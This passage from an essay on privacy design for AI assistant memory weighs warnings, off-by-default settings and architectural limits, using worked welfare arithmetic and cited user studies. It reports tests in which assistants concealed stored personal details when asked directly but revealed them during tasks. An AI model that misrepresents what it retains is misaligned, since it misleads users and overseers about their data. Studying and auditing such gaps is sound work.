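Suppose the 27 people at risk each gain 30 units from memory instead of 2, and still suffer a harm of 50. Turning memory on by default then gives a total of 1,206 units, and a perfect warning, which leads all 27 to switch it off, gives 1,746. The limit gives slightly more, about 1,775, because the 27 keep most of the help and end up 14 units ahead each. This assumes the limit spares the notes they rely on, which a ban on all health notes might not.

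### Giving more weight to the worst off

Adding up units treats a loss of 48 for one person as no worse than a loss of 2 each for 24 people, which many would reject. At 3%, on by default stops being better than off once a unit lost counts for more than about 1.35 times a unit gained. With the original limit, a unit lost would have to count for about six times a unit gained, because each person at risk loses only 8.4 units.

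A stricter rule would judge each design only by its worst-off user. Under that rule, memory off by default leaves nobody below 0, so it beats memory on by default, even with the limit. But if vulnerable users gain 30 units, on by default with the limit wins, because it leaves everyone better off than they would be with memory off.

### The three protections side by side

| | Warning | Off by default | Architectural limit |
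|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must know | What the notice means in their own case | Nothing, until someone asks them to turn memory on | Nothing |
| Who is protected | People who notice it, understand it and act | People who leave the setting alone | Every user, and sometimes third parties |
| What is lost | Attention, and the benefits for people who switch off needlessly | All the benefits for passive users | Some benefits for everyone, including experts |
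| How a provider could defeat it | Bad timing, vague wording or too many notices | Slanted or repeated requests to turn memory on | A narrow definition, a second copy of the data or a quiet redesign |
| How an outsider could check it | Test whether the people who heed it are those at risk | Open a new account, and ask how many users switched after a prompt | Plant details and look for them later, or inspect the system |

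Defaults are the easiest to check, because anyone can open an account. Giving an assistant details and checking whether they resurface can show that a limit has failed but can't prove that it works. Jarin and colleagues found that assistants kept some details hidden when asked about them directly but revealed them when given a task. Replika, for instance, revealed health details only during a task.

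A limit can also fail without bad intent. In the same tests, Claude's memory kept none of the identifying details, such as phone numbers, from ordinary conversations, but it kept half of them when pasted text contained cues such as "remember". An outside check should therefore include messy documents like those people paste into a chat.

### Combining them

Keeping memory off by default works much better when combined with a limit. Suppose 45 of the 900 passive users (5%) are at risk, and the provider persuades 630 of the 900 to turn memory on. If all 45 are among the 630, perhaps because ill or lonely people have the most reason to say yes, the total is −990 units, more than twice the loss from having memory on for everyone. With the limit, the total for the same 630 people is +558 units.

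Rules about how providers ask people to leave a default would also help. Willis considers barring companies from treating people differently for keeping a protective default, requiring people to keep the default for some time before they can leave it, and putting an intermediary between the company and the customer. But Willis points out that such rules often restrict choice, which the default was supposed to preserve.

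Warnings and limits work together less easily. Once the limit is in place, a person who switches off gives up 1.6 units to avoid a possible harm of 10. A warning then raises the total only if more than 16% of the people who heed it are at risk, compared with 4% without the limit. At the 3% rate, a general warning that 90 people heed at random would now lower the total by 117. With a good limit, the provider should drop broad warnings and keep rare, specific ones about whatever the limit doesn't cover.

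Even specific controls can be too demanding for users. Taheri and colleagues discussed a memory switch for each message with eight people, and four declined it. One explained that they couldn't define in advance when a fact would be relevant. All five people who discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and uses liked the idea.

The most promising combination turns harmless notes on by default and leaves sensitive ones off. Suppose harmless notes, such as a preferred lesson length, provide 1.5 of the 2 units of benefit, and sensitive notes cause all the harm. Passive users then gain 1,350 in total whether 3% or 5% are at risk, and none of them loses. The gain shrinks with each note the system misclassifies. People who need the sensitive notes can turn them on, with a limit to reduce the harm. Jarin and colleagues recommend something close to this combination, with opt-in controls,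 limits on collection, and stricter consent or access rules for riskier information.
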